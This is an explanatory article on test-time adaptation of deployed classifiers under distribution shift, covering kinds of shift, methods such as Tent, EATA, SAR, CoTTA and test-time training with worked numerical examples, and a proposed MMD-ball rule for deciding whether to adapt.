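# Test-time adaptation under distribution shift: when adapting a deployed model helps and when it cannot reduce risk

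## Deployed models, distribution shift and adaptation without labels

Test-time adaptation (TTA) methods update a trained machine-learning model while it is in use, from the inputs it receives and without the correct answers. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as the type of object in a photograph or the diagnosis for a scan. A classifier is trained on inputs paired with their correct classes, called labels, but in deployment it receives only the inputs. Accuracy usually drops if these inputs differ from the training data, and TTA methods are meant to recover some of the lost accuracy.

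*Adapting on the fly to test time distribution shift* (Zhang, 2020) gives the example of handwriting recognition software with a new user, who writes a character that could be a "2" with a loop or an "a". Based on the training data, "2" is the better guess. But this user writes other "2"s without loops, which makes "a" more likely, and the software can learn this from the user's unlabelled characters.

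Liang, He and Tan (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, trace test-time adaptation to 1998, when speech researchers adapted an acoustic model to a new speaker from unlabelled recordings. Xiao and Snoek (2024), in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, date the start of work on deep networks to around 2020. Most of that work deals with images.

### Risk, and how a change of inputs raises it

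A loss function scores how wrong one prediction is. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of a model f on a distribution P is its expected loss,

R(f; P) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)],

where P generates the input x and its label y together. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, use this definition, and with the 0-1 loss it comes down to the error rate. The source distribution is the one behind the training data; the target distribution is the one the model meets in deployment. A model has no risk in the abstract, only a risk on some stated distribution, so its risk can rise while the model itself stays exactly as it was.

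*When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the accuracy of a frozen image classifier on CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark of small photographs with fifteen kinds of artificial corruption. The classifier got 91.2% of images right when the corruption was a change in brightness and 25.0% when it was impulse noise, which scatters stray pixels over the picture, so its error rates were 8.8% and 75.0%. If a camera delivers nine brightness-altered images for every noisy one, the risk is 0.9 × 8.8% + 0.1 × 75.0% = 15.42%. If the sensor then ages and half the images are noisy, the risk is 0.5 × 8.8% + 0.5 × 75.0% = 41.90%. The risk rises because hard images have become more common, even though no image's correct label has changed.

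### Three kinds of shift

A distribution shift is any change in the joint distribution p(x, y) of inputs and labels. The joint distribution factors as p(x) p(y|x) or as p(y) p(x|y), and the kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

Under **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, while p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driving system that learned in clear weather and now works in fog. The ageing camera is another example. A classifier that picked the most likely label for every input would remain the best available, although its error could still grow if ambiguous inputs became more common. Real classifiers fall short of that ideal, and *Shift Happens* (2021) points out that covariate shift can then degrade them.

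Under **prior shift**, the class frequencies p(y) change while the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x|y), stays the same. An example is a screening model that moves to a region where the disease is more common. Suppose that in both regions a marker shows up in 90% of ill patients and 9% of healthy ones. Where 1% of people are ill, a patient with the marker has about a 9% chance of being ill. Where 10% are ill, the chance is about 53%, so the more likely diagnosis changes from healthy to ill.

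**Conditional shift** is a change in p(y|x) itself. Maharana and colleagues describe a road surface whose visual features meant "safe" in dry weather and mean "unsafe" in the wet. Taken literally, this definition also covers most prior shifts, since the marker's meaning changed in the screening example too. But in that example the class frequencies account for the whole change, and anyone who knows the new frequencies can compute the correction with Bayes' rule. There is no such formula for the wet road. *Shift Happens* says shifts of this kind are generally hard to adapt to because the relation between input and label has changed in an unknown way.

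The names of these shifts vary. Maharana and colleagues, like Xiao and Snoek, use "concept shift" for a change in p(y|x) with fixed p(x), and reserve "conditional shift" for a change in p(x|y) with fixed class frequencies. For example, conditional shift occurs when the class "car" consists mostly of sedans in training and mostly of trucks later.

Most theoretical work on distribution shift concerns covariate shift and prior shift. In each, one conditional distribution stays fixed, which makes them comparatively easy to treat mathematically, as *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) observes. TTA research is narrower still, with the large majority of methods addressing covariate shift, according to Xiao and Snoek.

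In real deployments, different kinds of shift can occur together. A clinic that opens in a new region may have a different scanner, a sicker population and doctors who use a different threshold for diagnosing illness, which produces all three kinds of shift at once. In video, a change in how the images look tends to come with a change in the mix of classes, because consecutive frames show the same few objects. For example, when a car drives into fog behind a lorry, its camera records foggy images in which lorries are overrepresented.

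Such mixing can make a method fail even if it works well under one shift alone. Zhang and colleagues tested a classifier trained on photographs using PACS, a dataset that also contains art, cartoons and sketches. One adaptation method worked well whether the styles arrived in blocks or shuffled. But when the same images were grouped by class, so that a batch held mostly one class, its accuracy fell to 22.58%, compared with 50.88% for the unadapted model.

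The definitions of prior and covariate shift overlap, as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out. If every image has exactly one correct label, a change in class frequencies alone satisfies both definitions. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) adds that, under its assumptions, nobody can tell the two apart from the data alone. An operator who says "this is only covariate shift" is therefore often making an assumption.

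### The test-time adaptation protocol

Details differ from method to method, but the usual sequence runs as follows.

1. Developers train a model on labelled source data and store its parameters, the numbers that training has set. A frozen copy of this source model is the *unadapted model*.
2. In deployment, a batch of unlabelled inputs arrives. It may hold a single image or, say, 64.
3. An update rule alters part of the model, using a signal that needs no labels, such as how confident the model's own predictions are.
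4. The updated model predicts labels for the batch.
5. The system either resets to the source parameters or carries the altered state over to the next batch.

Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, write the third step as φ⁺ = Update(φ; D), where D is the test data and φ is whatever the system may overwrite (parameters, running statistics or an external memory). Standard TTA never uses the correct labels, at this step or later. The source data are usually unavailable too, often because of privacy or bandwidth constraints. The update therefore optimises a proxy for accuracy, with no check on whether accuracy itself improves.

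The main variants differ in the fifth step. In *single-batch adaptation*, the system resets for every batch, so its predictions for one batch do not depend on any other, and a bad update affects only one batch. But all the evidence for each update has to come from a handful of inputs, and Xiao and Snoek note that batch-wise methods need the whole batch to come from one distribution. Adapting to one input at a time removes that requirement, but a method that does this cannot improve as more target data come in.

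In *online adaptation*, the system sees each batch once, in order, and carries its state from one batch to the next, so earlier batches affect how it handles the current one. This helps when the whole stream comes from one new distribution, as online methods typically assume.

*Continual adaptation* drops that assumption. The target distribution keeps changing without notice, and the state carries over through each change. Liang and colleagues treat this as a special case of online adaptation. In the most common test, as Maharana and colleagues describe it, the model adapts to fifteen corruptions in a fixed order with no reset. On CIFAR-10-C, each corruption has 10,000 images, for a total of 150,000, and some researchers repeat the sequence ten times. Long streams risk error accumulation, in which early mistakes feed into later updates and compound, and catastrophic forgetting, in which updates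 gradually overwrite the general competence that developers validated before release.

### How TTA differs from its neighbours

*Domain adaptation* also uses unlabelled target data, but before deployment and normally together with the labelled source data. The model is then frozen. A source-free version needs only the trained model and the full set of target inputs, and makes several passes over those inputs before predicting anything. Liang and colleagues count this as a form of TTA, but Xiao and Snoek keep it separate because TTA adapts the model during prediction. *Domain generalisation* uses no target data at all. Developers train the model on one or more source domains, hoping it will work on unseen ones, and do not change it after deployment.

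*Retraining with labels* is the most direct remedy. Fresh labels give the correct answers for current inputs, so retraining can address conditional shift, where the old answers are wrong. It requires annotation and time. If a company logs its deployed model's inputs and fine-tunes the model offline later, Niu and colleagues class that as training rather than TTA, because the running system gains nothing from it in the meantime.

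*In-context learning* is the related method most likely to be confused with TTA. A language model receives a few worked examples in its prompt and uses them to handle the next case. *Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-context Learners* (2025) describes the examples as pairs of inputs and desired outputs, so labels are present, and contrasts this with refining the model's parameters on test data. *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (2026) treats the prompt as an update in "input space", but agrees that no parameter changes. Niu and colleagues take a narrower view, arguing that the intermediate values a language model stores as it reads a text are part of ordinary inference, and count as learning only if feedback from the test data explicitly modifies them. In-context learning falls outside the definition of TTA used here because someone supplies labels and the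 model does not change.

### Keep, adapt or withdraw

An operator who suspects a shift can keep the unadapted model, adapt it, or withdraw it, which means taking it offline until it has been repaired or replaced. Schirmer and colleagues insist on the third option because they see TTA as a temporary way to extend a model's life, and a model may eventually degrade so far that only retraining will do. They also warn that adaptation often fails silently. However, withdrawing a large model while it still works wastes a great deal of money on retraining.

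Ariq, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Whether to Adapt*, frame the choice between keeping a model and adapting it in terms of the update's *excess risk*, which is the adapted model's risk minus the unadapted model's risk on the same target distribution. Adaptation helped if the excess risk is negative.

The ageing camera shows why the baseline has to be this one. Zhang and colleagues also tested an update that recomputes the network's internal normalisation statistics from the incoming images. It raised accuracy on impulse noise from 25.0% to 59.5% and lowered accuracy on brightness changes from 91.2% to 90.6%. If bright and noisy images arrive in separate batches, the error rates for different mixes work out like this:

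| Share of noisy images | Unadapted model | Adapted model | Excess risk (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.80% | 9.40% | +0.60 |
| 10% | 15.42% | 12.51% | −2.91 |
| 50% | 41.90% | 24.95% | −16.95 |

The adapted model's error alone is not enough to tell whether adaptation helps. It rises from 9.40% to 24.95% down the table, but adaptation helps most where the error is highest. With no noisy images, the error is only 9.40%, but it would have been slightly lower without the update. Comparing one adaptation method with another is not enough either, because both may be worse than leaving the model unchanged.

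An adapted model can have negative excess risk and still not be good enough. Suppose the operator's tolerance, the highest risk they will accept, is 20%. With 10% noisy images, both the original and adapted models are within the limit, so adapting helps but isn't necessary. With 50%, adapting removes about 17 percentage points of error but the model is still over the limit, so an operator who has only these two models should withdraw the model from use.

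This arithmetic requires labels, which the operator does not have. *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (2026) gives an example with three possible inputs, which occur 45%, 25% and 30% of the time in each of two hypothetical worlds. Only the label probabilities differ between the worlds. Adapting the model lowers its error rate from 56.25% to 25% in the first world but raises it from 21% to 52.75% in the second.

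## How the main methods update a model

The methods use different proxies for accuracy: the average activations inside the network, the confidence of the predictions, their agreement across altered copies of an image, or performance on an artificial task whose answers are known. Each proxy tracks accuracy only if the shift meets some condition, which the operator usually cannot check from the inputs. Most of the basic techniques date from 2020 to 2023, and several methods from 2025 modify them.

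### Re-estimating normalisation statistics

Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers. For each internal feature z, such a layer subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation σ, and then applies a scale γ and an offset β:

ẑ = (z − μ) / σ,  output = γẑ + β.

The model learns γ and β during training, like any other parameters. In ordinary deployment, μ and σ are stored values computed from the source data. If the inputs change, the stored values no longer match them, and the later layers receive numbers outside the range they were trained on.

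Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, estimate μ and σ afresh from the unlabelled target images. A small batch gives noisy estimates, so they mix the source statistics (subscript s) with the target statistics (subscript t):

μ̄ = N/(N+n) · μₛ + n/(N+n) · μₜ,  σ̄² = N/(N+n) · σₛ² + n/(N+n) · σₜ².

Here n is the number of target images, and N is the weight given to the source statistics, measured in images. A very large N leaves the model unadapted, and N = 0 ignores the source statistics. For batches of fewer than 32 images, they suggest an N between 8 and 128.

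Suppose one feature separates cars from lorries. The source data contain equal numbers of both, with cars near −1 and lorries near +1, so the feature's mean is 0 and its standard deviation is about 1. The next layer classifies anything above 0 as a lorry. A new camera then adds 2 to every value, which raises the mean to 2. Cars are now at 1 and lorries at 3, so the network classifies everything as a lorry. Subtracting the new mean returns the two classes to −1 and +1 without changing any weights. With a batch of 8 images and N = 16, however, the mixed mean is 8/24 × 2 ≈ 0.67, which puts cars at 0.33, and the network still misclassifies them. With 64 images the mixed mean is 1.6, so cars are at −0.6 and the network classifies them correctly.

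The repair is complete only if the shift changes only the means and variances of the features, as Schneider and colleagues state. If noise gives some cars higher feature values than some lorries, subtraction and division cannot restore the order. The mix of classes also has to stay roughly constant. If the camera has not changed but a batch contains only lorries, the batch mean is 1. Subtracting it centres the lorries on 0, so the network calls about half of them cars.

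Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* that batch statistics are also unreliable when batches are very small or mix several distributions. They recommend networks with group or layer normalisation, which compute statistics within each input. Normalisation in these networks does not depend on how inputs are batched, but there are no batch statistics to re-estimate.

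*Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) points to an earlier form of the technique in domain adaptation, called adaptive batch normalisation (AdaBN). Researchers still use the technique on its own, and the adapted model in the 2026 ageing-camera example used this kind of update. Many methods also use it as a first step before changing parameters.

### Entropy minimisation

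The best known of these is Tent, short for "test entropy". Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, adapt a model by making its predictions more confident. Their loss is the entropy of the predicted class probabilities,

H(p) = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c,

which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same share.

As a batch passes through the network, Tent discards the source statistics and computes μ and σ from the batch at each layer. After the network makes its predictions, Tent computes the gradient of their entropy with respect to the scales γ and offsets β, then adjusts these parameters slightly to reduce the entropy. By default, this update comes after the prediction, so it affects predictions only from the next batch onward. All other parameters stay frozen. The scales and offsets make up less than 1% of the model's parameters. Wang and colleagues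 chose them for stability, because the trained weights are the only information about the source data that the system still has.

The entropy loss does not use the correct label. Suppose a two-class model gives an image a 0.7 probability of showing a lorry. The entropy is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If an update raises the probability to 0.9, the entropy falls to 0.33 nats, whether the image shows a lorry or a car. The log loss, which does use the label, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. It falls from 0.36 to 0.11 if the image shows a lorry and rises from 1.20 to 2.30 if it shows a car. The 0-1 loss does not change in either case, because the predicted class is the same.

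A two-class prediction updated only by its own entropy gradient would never switch class. The model's score, z = ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the predicted probability of "lorry", is positive when the model favours "lorry". The derivative of the entropy with respect to z is −z·p(1−p), so a small gradient-descent step always moves z further from zero. Tent can correct mistakes only because all images share the model's parameters, so updates driven by confident predictions can move uncertain ones across the decision boundary.

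Suppose the only adjustable parameter is an offset b that the model adds to every score, and a batch contains scores of 2, 1.5 and −0.3. The first two images push b up with a combined gradient of about 0.43, while the third pushes it down with a gradient of about 0.07. So b rises until the model also classifies the third image as a lorry. This corrects an error if the image shows a lorry obscured by fog, but creates one if it shows a car. Nothing in the loss prevents b from rising further, until the model predicts "lorry" even for cars with clearly negative scores and its entropy is near zero on every image.

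This end state is called collapse. Wang and colleagues recognised that optimising a single prediction can be solved trivially by putting all the probability on the most likely class. To prevent this, they optimise shared parameters over whole batches. But predicting one class for the entire batch also minimises the loss, and the 2023 paper by Niu and colleagues describes models that did this under severe shifts.

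Entropy minimisation helps when the confident predictions are mostly right and the uncertain inputs belong to the same classes as the confident ones they resemble. Wang and colleagues found some evidence for this, since low-entropy predictions on corrupted images had lower error rates. The *change* in entropy tracked the *change* in loss much more weakly, with a rank correlation of only 0.22 across types and levels of corruption.

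Liang and colleagues list mutual information as one of several alternative objectives. The method maximises the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. A two-class model that confidently splits a batch in half scores ln 2 − 0 ≈ 0.69, while a model that has collapsed to one class scores 0 − 0 = 0. This removes the incentive to collapse, but it also penalises correct predictions on a batch that contains only one class, such as lorries.

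*Pseudo-labelling*, which is closely related to entropy minimisation, trains the model on its own predictions as if they were correct labels. *Selective Label Enhancement Learning for Test-Time Adaptation* (Hu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) presents a version called PASLE, which keeps several candidate labels for an uncertain image. Suppose the model gives probabilities of 0.60 for car, 0.35 for lorry and 0.05 for bus, and the threshold τ is 0.3. PASLE rules out bus, which trails car by 0.55, but keeps lorry, which trails by only 0.25. It then trains the model to raise the combined probability of car and lorry. An image gets a single label only if the most probable class is more than τ ahead of every other class.

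Hu and colleagues justify the rule with a short proof. Assume each predicted probability is within τ/2 of what the best possible target model would give. Correcting two classes' probabilities can then close a gap of at most τ between them, so a class that trails the top one by more than τ cannot be the most likely under that model. The proof is sound, but nobody can verify the assumption without labels. PASLE also lowers τ by a fixed amount at each step, down to a floor, because the model is expected to get closer to the best one, but τ falls even if adaptation goes wrong.

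### Filters, penalties and flat minima

*Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduces EATA, which keeps Tent's loss and adjustable parameters but skips every image whose entropy E is above a threshold E₀. The paper sets E₀ at 0.4 times the natural logarithm of the number of classes. Each remaining image gets a weight of exp(E₀ − E). With 1,000 classes the threshold is 2.76, so an image with an entropy of 0.5 gets a weight of 9.6 and one with an entropy of 2.5 gets a weight of 1.3. With two classes the threshold is 0.28, so EATA would skip the image in the earlier example even at a confidence of 0.9.

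A second filter compares each prediction with a running average of earlier ones and skips the image if the two are too similar. Its main purpose is to save computation, since similar images produce similar gradients. Neither filter screens out confident mistakes, and the first gives them a high weight.

EATA also limits forgetting. It adds a penalty to the loss,

λ Σᵢ ωᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²,

where θᵢ is an adjustable parameter, θᵢ⁰ its source value, λ the strength of the penalty and ωᵢ the parameter's importance. If one parameter is 100 times as important as another, moving it by 0.01 costs as much as moving the other by 0.1. To estimate the importance, EATA runs the source model on a small set of unlabelled images from the source distribution, takes its predictions as labels, and averages the squared gradient of the loss for each parameter. This happens once, before adaptation starts.

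About 500 images are enough for a 1,000-class problem, according to the 2022 paper, but they have to be collected. The paper suggests selecting them from the incoming stream with a detector for unfamiliar inputs, so the safeguard depends on the detector's quality. A follow-up, *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024), keeps the penalty.

SAR, the method from the 2023 paper by Niu and colleagues, starts from the observation that a few images produce very large gradients shortly before a model collapses. Filtering by gradient size would be the obvious remedy, but gradients have different scales in different models and under different shifts, so no single threshold works. SAR therefore filters by entropy, as EATA does. That leaves some confident images with large gradients, and to make the model less sensitive to them, SAR minimises the worst entropy in a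 small neighbourhood of the current parameters:

min over θ of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of E(x; θ + ε).

Each SAR update takes two gradient computations. The first finds the direction in which entropy rises fastest, and SAR moves the parameters a distance ρ in that direction. It computes the second gradient there and applies it to the original parameters. This favours flat regions of the loss, where a bad update does little damage. A model in a flat region can still make wrong predictions, and a collapsed model may have very flat entropy.

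SAR has a recovery rule for when the model collapses. It tracks a moving average of the entropy, which SAR tries to reduce, and restores the source parameters when the average falls below a small threshold. The rule can detect a collapse, but not a model that makes many mistakes with ordinary levels of confidence.

SAR², a successor to SAR described in *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), treats collapse as a problem of the internal features as well as the outputs. It adds a bank of prototype features and two penalties meant to keep the features from collapsing.

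### Averaging over copies and over time

*MEMO* (Zhang, Levine and Finn, 2021) needs only one test image to adapt a model. It makes altered copies of the image, averages the model's predictions over them, and takes one gradient step to reduce the entropy of this average. The step may change any parameter in the network. The adapted model then predicts on the original image, and adaptation starts again from the source model for the next image.

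MEMO averages the predictions across augmented copies of an input before computing entropy, and this order matters. Suppose the model assigns two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on one copy, and 0.1 and 0.9 on another. Each prediction has an entropy of only 0.33 nats, so Tent, which averages the entropies, would have little loss to reduce. The averaged prediction is 0.5 and 0.5, which has the highest possible entropy, 0.69 nats, and MEMO can reduce its loss only by making the copies agree.

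Adapting to altered copies of an input helps only if the alterations leave the correct label unchanged. That is a safe assumption for a slight colour change in a photograph of a lorry, but mirroring a handwritten "b" turns it into a "d". Zhang and colleagues reward confidence because they also assume that class boundaries run where few inputs lie. If the model confidently makes the same mistake on every copy, the loss is already near its minimum, so the update does little to correct it.

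CoTTA, which Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, designed for streams that keep changing, averages over time as well. It runs two copies of the network, a student that learns and a teacher that supplies the targets. Each batch goes through these steps:

1. The teacher predicts class probabilities. If the source model's confidence on the input is low, the teacher's predictions on altered copies (32 in the experiments on small images) are averaged to form the target.
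2. A gradient step moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's. All of the student's parameters may change.
3. The teacher's weights become α times their old value plus (1 − α) times the student's, with α close to 1.
4. Each student weight returns to its source value with a small probability, 1% in the original experiments.

The system outputs the teacher's prediction. Averaging smooths out errors that differ from step to step, but an error that the student makes consistently will eventually reach the teacher. Wang and colleagues warn that self-training under a strong shift may reinforce wrong predictions, and that the model may fail to recover even when easier data return. The fourth step is meant to prevent this. At 1% per step, a weight goes 100 steps on average between restorations, which keeps the student from drifting too far but undoes useful changes at the same rate as harmful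 ones.

Later methods have altered most of these parts. Maharana and colleagues describe RMT (2023), which filters out unreliable inputs before they influence the teacher, and C-CoTTA (2025), which tries to stop one class from encroaching on another during adaptation. *CTTA-T* (2025) applies the scheme to text and restores source weights in the teacher instead of the student, to avoid disturbing parameters that matter for prediction. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) varies both the restoration probability and the speed of the teacher. Even at α = 0.9999, where each new student contributes one part in 10,000 to the teacher, accuracy declined when the stream was long enough.

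### Periodic resets

A much simpler safeguard is to restore the source weights at regular intervals. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) does this every 1,000 steps, or every 64,000 images with 64 images per batch. Between resets, it uses EATA's filtered entropy loss without the penalty.

Such a schedule needs no detector. It puts a limit on how long a bad update can last, although not on the harm it does in the meantime: a model that goes wrong after 100 steps stays wrong for the other 900. A model that has adapted well loses its gains at each reset and has to earn them again. The right interval depends on how fast the model learns and how fast it deteriorates, and Press and colleagues chose theirs on held-out corruptions, for which they had labels. (They use the word "collapse" for any fall below the unadapted model's accuracy, which is broader than predicting one or a few classes.)

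### Self-supervised test-time training

Test-time training (TTT) updates a model using a second task with known answers. In the original version, published by Sun and colleagues in 2020, the model predicts how far an image has been rotated. The software applies the rotation, so the correct answer is always available, even for an image from an unfamiliar distribution.

The network has a shared part with parameters θ_b, followed by two branches: θ_c for the main classification and θ_s for the rotation task. As the 2023 paper by Niu and colleagues sets it out, developers first train everything together on labelled source data,

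min over θ_b, θ_c, θ_s of E[L_C(x, y; θ_b, θ_c) + L_S(x; θ_b, θ_s)],

where L_C is the classification loss and L_S the rotation loss. When a test image arrives, the system adjusts only the shared part to reduce the rotation loss on that image, which gives new parameters θ_b′. It then classifies the image with θ_b′ and the old θ_c.

Better rotation predictions do not guarantee better classifications. If the update moves θ_b a small distance η against the gradient of L_S, the classification loss changes by approximately −η ∇L_C · ∇L_S, where both gradients are with respect to θ_b. The classification loss therefore falls only if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. Joint training encourages this on the source data, but computing ∇L_C on the target data requires labels.

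The artificial task also has to make sense in the new setting. Microscope slides have no natural "up", so a rotation task would teach the network little about them. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues add that too much progress on the artificial task could interfere with the main one. Their method does not use an artificial task, and it works on models that are already trained, whereas TTT requires developers to plan for it before training. The name TTT has since spread to other settings, including updates of language models.

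### Correcting the outputs

Under prior shift, the network's features are still sound, so the system can leave every weight alone and correct the predicted probabilities for the new class frequencies with Bayes' rule:

pₜ(y|x) = pₛ(y|x) w_y / Σ_k pₛ(k|x) w_k,  where w_y = pₜ(y) / pₛ(y).

In the earlier screening example, where the share of ill people rises from 1% to 10%, the weight is 0.10/0.01 = 10 for "ill" and 0.90/0.99 ≈ 0.91 for "healthy". For a patient with the marker, the formula raises the probability of illness from 9% to 53%.

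The operator can often estimate the new frequencies without labels. The marker appears in 90% of ill patients and 9% of healthy ones, so if a share π of the new population is ill, the share with the marker is 0.90π + 0.09(1 − π). If 17.1% of the new patients have the marker, then π = (0.171 − 0.09)/0.81 = 10%. The two rates come from labelled source data, and they must differ clearly because the method divides by their difference. The predicted probabilities also need to be accurate on the source distribution, because the formula rescales any errors in them.

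The correction depends on the two rates staying the same. Suppose instead that the share of people who are ill stays at 1%, but a new test kit shows the marker in 16.4% of healthy patients. The marker again appears in 17.1% of all patients, so the calculation again estimates that 10% are ill, and the corrected output for a patient with the marker is again 53%. The true figure is about 5%, so the uncorrected output of 9% was closer.

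Output correction and normalisation re-estimation have opposite effects when class frequencies change. If lorries become more common, output correction makes the model more likely to predict "lorry", while re-estimation makes the features of typical lorries less distinctive. An operator who mistakes one kind of distribution shift for another may therefore move the predictions in the wrong direction.

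| Method | What changes | Signal | What must be true for it to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation re-estimation | μ and σ in normalisation layers | Feature means and variances in the target inputs | The shift alters only means and variances, and the class mix stays stable |
| Tent | μ, σ, γ and β | Entropy of each prediction | Confident predictions are mostly right |
| PASLE | Model parameters | Single or candidate pseudo-labels | Predicted probabilities are within τ/2 of the best target model's |
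| EATA | Scales and offsets, with a penalty for moving important ones | Entropy of confident, non-redundant inputs | Harmful gradients come mostly from uncertain inputs, and source-like images are available |
| SAR | Scales and offsets, with a reset when entropy is very low | Worst nearby entropy of confident inputs | Confident predictions are mostly right, and flat regions limit the damage from the rest |
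| MEMO | All parameters, for one input at a time | Entropy of the average prediction over altered copies | The alterations preserve the label, and the copies do not share one mistake |
| CoTTA | All parameters, with random restoration | Predictions of an averaged teacher | The teacher is more accurate than the student |
| RDumb | Scales and offsets, with a reset every 1,000 steps | EATA's filtered entropy | Adaptation helps early on, and serious harm takes longer than the interval |
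| Test-time training | Shared layers | Loss on an artificial task | Progress on the artificial task carries over to the main one |
| Output correction | Predicted probabilities only | Estimated class frequencies | Inputs within each class keep their distribution |

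## The tolerance rule based on upper and lower risk

An operator who cannot confirm these conditions still has to decide whether to adapt at all. In May 2026 Ahanaf Hasan Ariq proposed a rule for this, in the first version of the preprint that Ariq and colleagues later revised as *Certifying Whether to Adapt*. The rule starts from a set of distributions, any of which might be the true target. A fixed model has some risk on each of them. Its *upper risk* is the highest of these risks and its *lower risk* is the lowest. The operator compares both with the tolerance:

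- If the upper risk is within the tolerance, leave the model alone.
- If the upper risk exceeds the tolerance and the lower risk does not, adapt.
- If both exceed the tolerance, adaptation is futile.

The first verdict is easy to justify because the model is good enough whichever distribution is the true one. The other two are harder to justify because they are claims about what adaptation can achieve, while both risks are those of the unadapted model.

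The proposal has had little scrutiny. Ariq wrote the first version alone, and it contains proofs but no experiments. A short version, *MMD-Balls as Credal Sets*, appeared at Epistemic Intelligence in Machine Learning, a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Its abstract offers "a principled decision criterion for when adaptation is warranted". According to its *calls for papers*, the workshop reviews anonymised papers of four to six pages, welcomes work in progress and is non-archival, so the same work can be published elsewhere. The revised preprint uses a different criterion, based on excess risk.

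### A model with two possible inputs

A small example from the revised preprint illustrates the whole rule. The input X is either 0 or 1, and the label Y differs from X with probability 0.02. X could be a warning light on a machine (1 when it is on) and Y a fault, so the light is wrong 2% of the time. The model always predicts 0, "no fault", regardless of the light.

If the light is on in a share q of cases, the model is wrong in 98% of those cases and in 2% of the others. Its risk is

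R(q) = 0.98q + 0.02(1 − q) = 0.02 + 0.96q.

In the source data the light is on in 20% of cases, so the source risk is 0.212. Suppose the operator knows only that the target share q lies between 10% and 30%. The risk rises steadily with q, so the lower risk is R(0.1) = 0.116 and the upper risk is R(0.3) = 0.308.

With a tolerance of 0.35, the operator should not adapt the model, because even the upper risk is acceptable. With a tolerance of 0.25, the operator should adapt it, because its risk is acceptable at a share of 10% but not at 30%. A tolerance of 0.10 is below even the lower risk, so the rule classes adaptation as futile.

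Here a single number, q, describes the whole input distribution. No such number describes a distribution of photographs, so a range like "between 10% and 30%" has no obvious equivalent. Ariq therefore uses a kernel to measure the distance between distributions.

### From similarities to a distance between distributions

A kernel k(x, x′) scores how similar two inputs are. Ariq uses a Gaussian kernel on the network's internal features,

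k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖²),

where z(x) is the list of features the network computes for x, and γ controls how quickly similarity falls as features move apart. Two images with identical features score 1, and two very different ones score close to 0. For the warning light a simpler kernel will do, which is 1 if the inputs are equal and 0 if they differ.

Every kernel has a space of functions called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). Each function in the space is a weighted sum of similarities to fixed inputs x₁, x₂, …, or a limit of such sums. The space has an inner product ⟨·,·⟩, which defines the angles between functions and the length ‖g‖ of a function g, called its norm. Under a Gaussian kernel, a function that changes sharply between similar inputs has a large norm. In the two-state example, a function is a pair of numbers, g(0) and g(1), and its norm under the simple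 kernel is the ordinary length √(g(0)² + g(1)²).

The *kernel mean embedding* of a distribution P is the average similarity function,

μ_P = E[k(X, ·)], with X drawn from P.

Its value at any point t is the average similarity between t and a random input from P. For the warning light this is the pair (1 − q, q), so the source becomes (0.8, 0.2). The embedding is useful because of a property proved in *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016). For every function g in the space,

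E_P[g(X)] = ⟨g, μ_P⟩,

so taking an average over P amounts to taking an inner product with one fixed vector.

The kernel determines how much information about a distribution the embedding retains. If k(x, x′) is the product of the two inputs, the embedding retains only the mean. A squared version retains the mean and the variance. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, report that with Gaussian kernels, two different distributions always have different embeddings. This guarantee applies only to the distributions of the kernel's inputs. If those inputs are a network's features, two image distributions that produce the same feature distribution have the same embedding.

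The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) between two distributions is the distance between their embeddings, ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖. Gretton and colleagues define it as the largest gap between the two averages E_P[g] and E_Q[g] that any function of norm at most 1 can produce, and prove that this equals the distance. It can also be written using average similarities:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

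where x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ are independent draws from Q.

The light is on in 20% of source cases and 30% of target cases. Two source inputs match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and two target inputs match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A source input and a target input match with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. MMD² is therefore 0.68 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.62 = 0.02, and the MMD is about 0.141. In general, the MMD is √2 times the difference between the two shares.

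MMD is attractive in deployment because none of these averages involves labels. The operator can estimate it by averaging the similarities over all pairs of inputs in two samples.

### A ball of distributions as a credal set

Ariq collects all input distributions Q within some distance ε of the source Pₛ:

C = {Q : MMD(Q, Pₛ) ≤ ε}.

This is a ball centred on the source. For the warning light, a radius of ε = 0.141 allows the share to move by 10 percentage points either way, so it can range from 10% to 30%.

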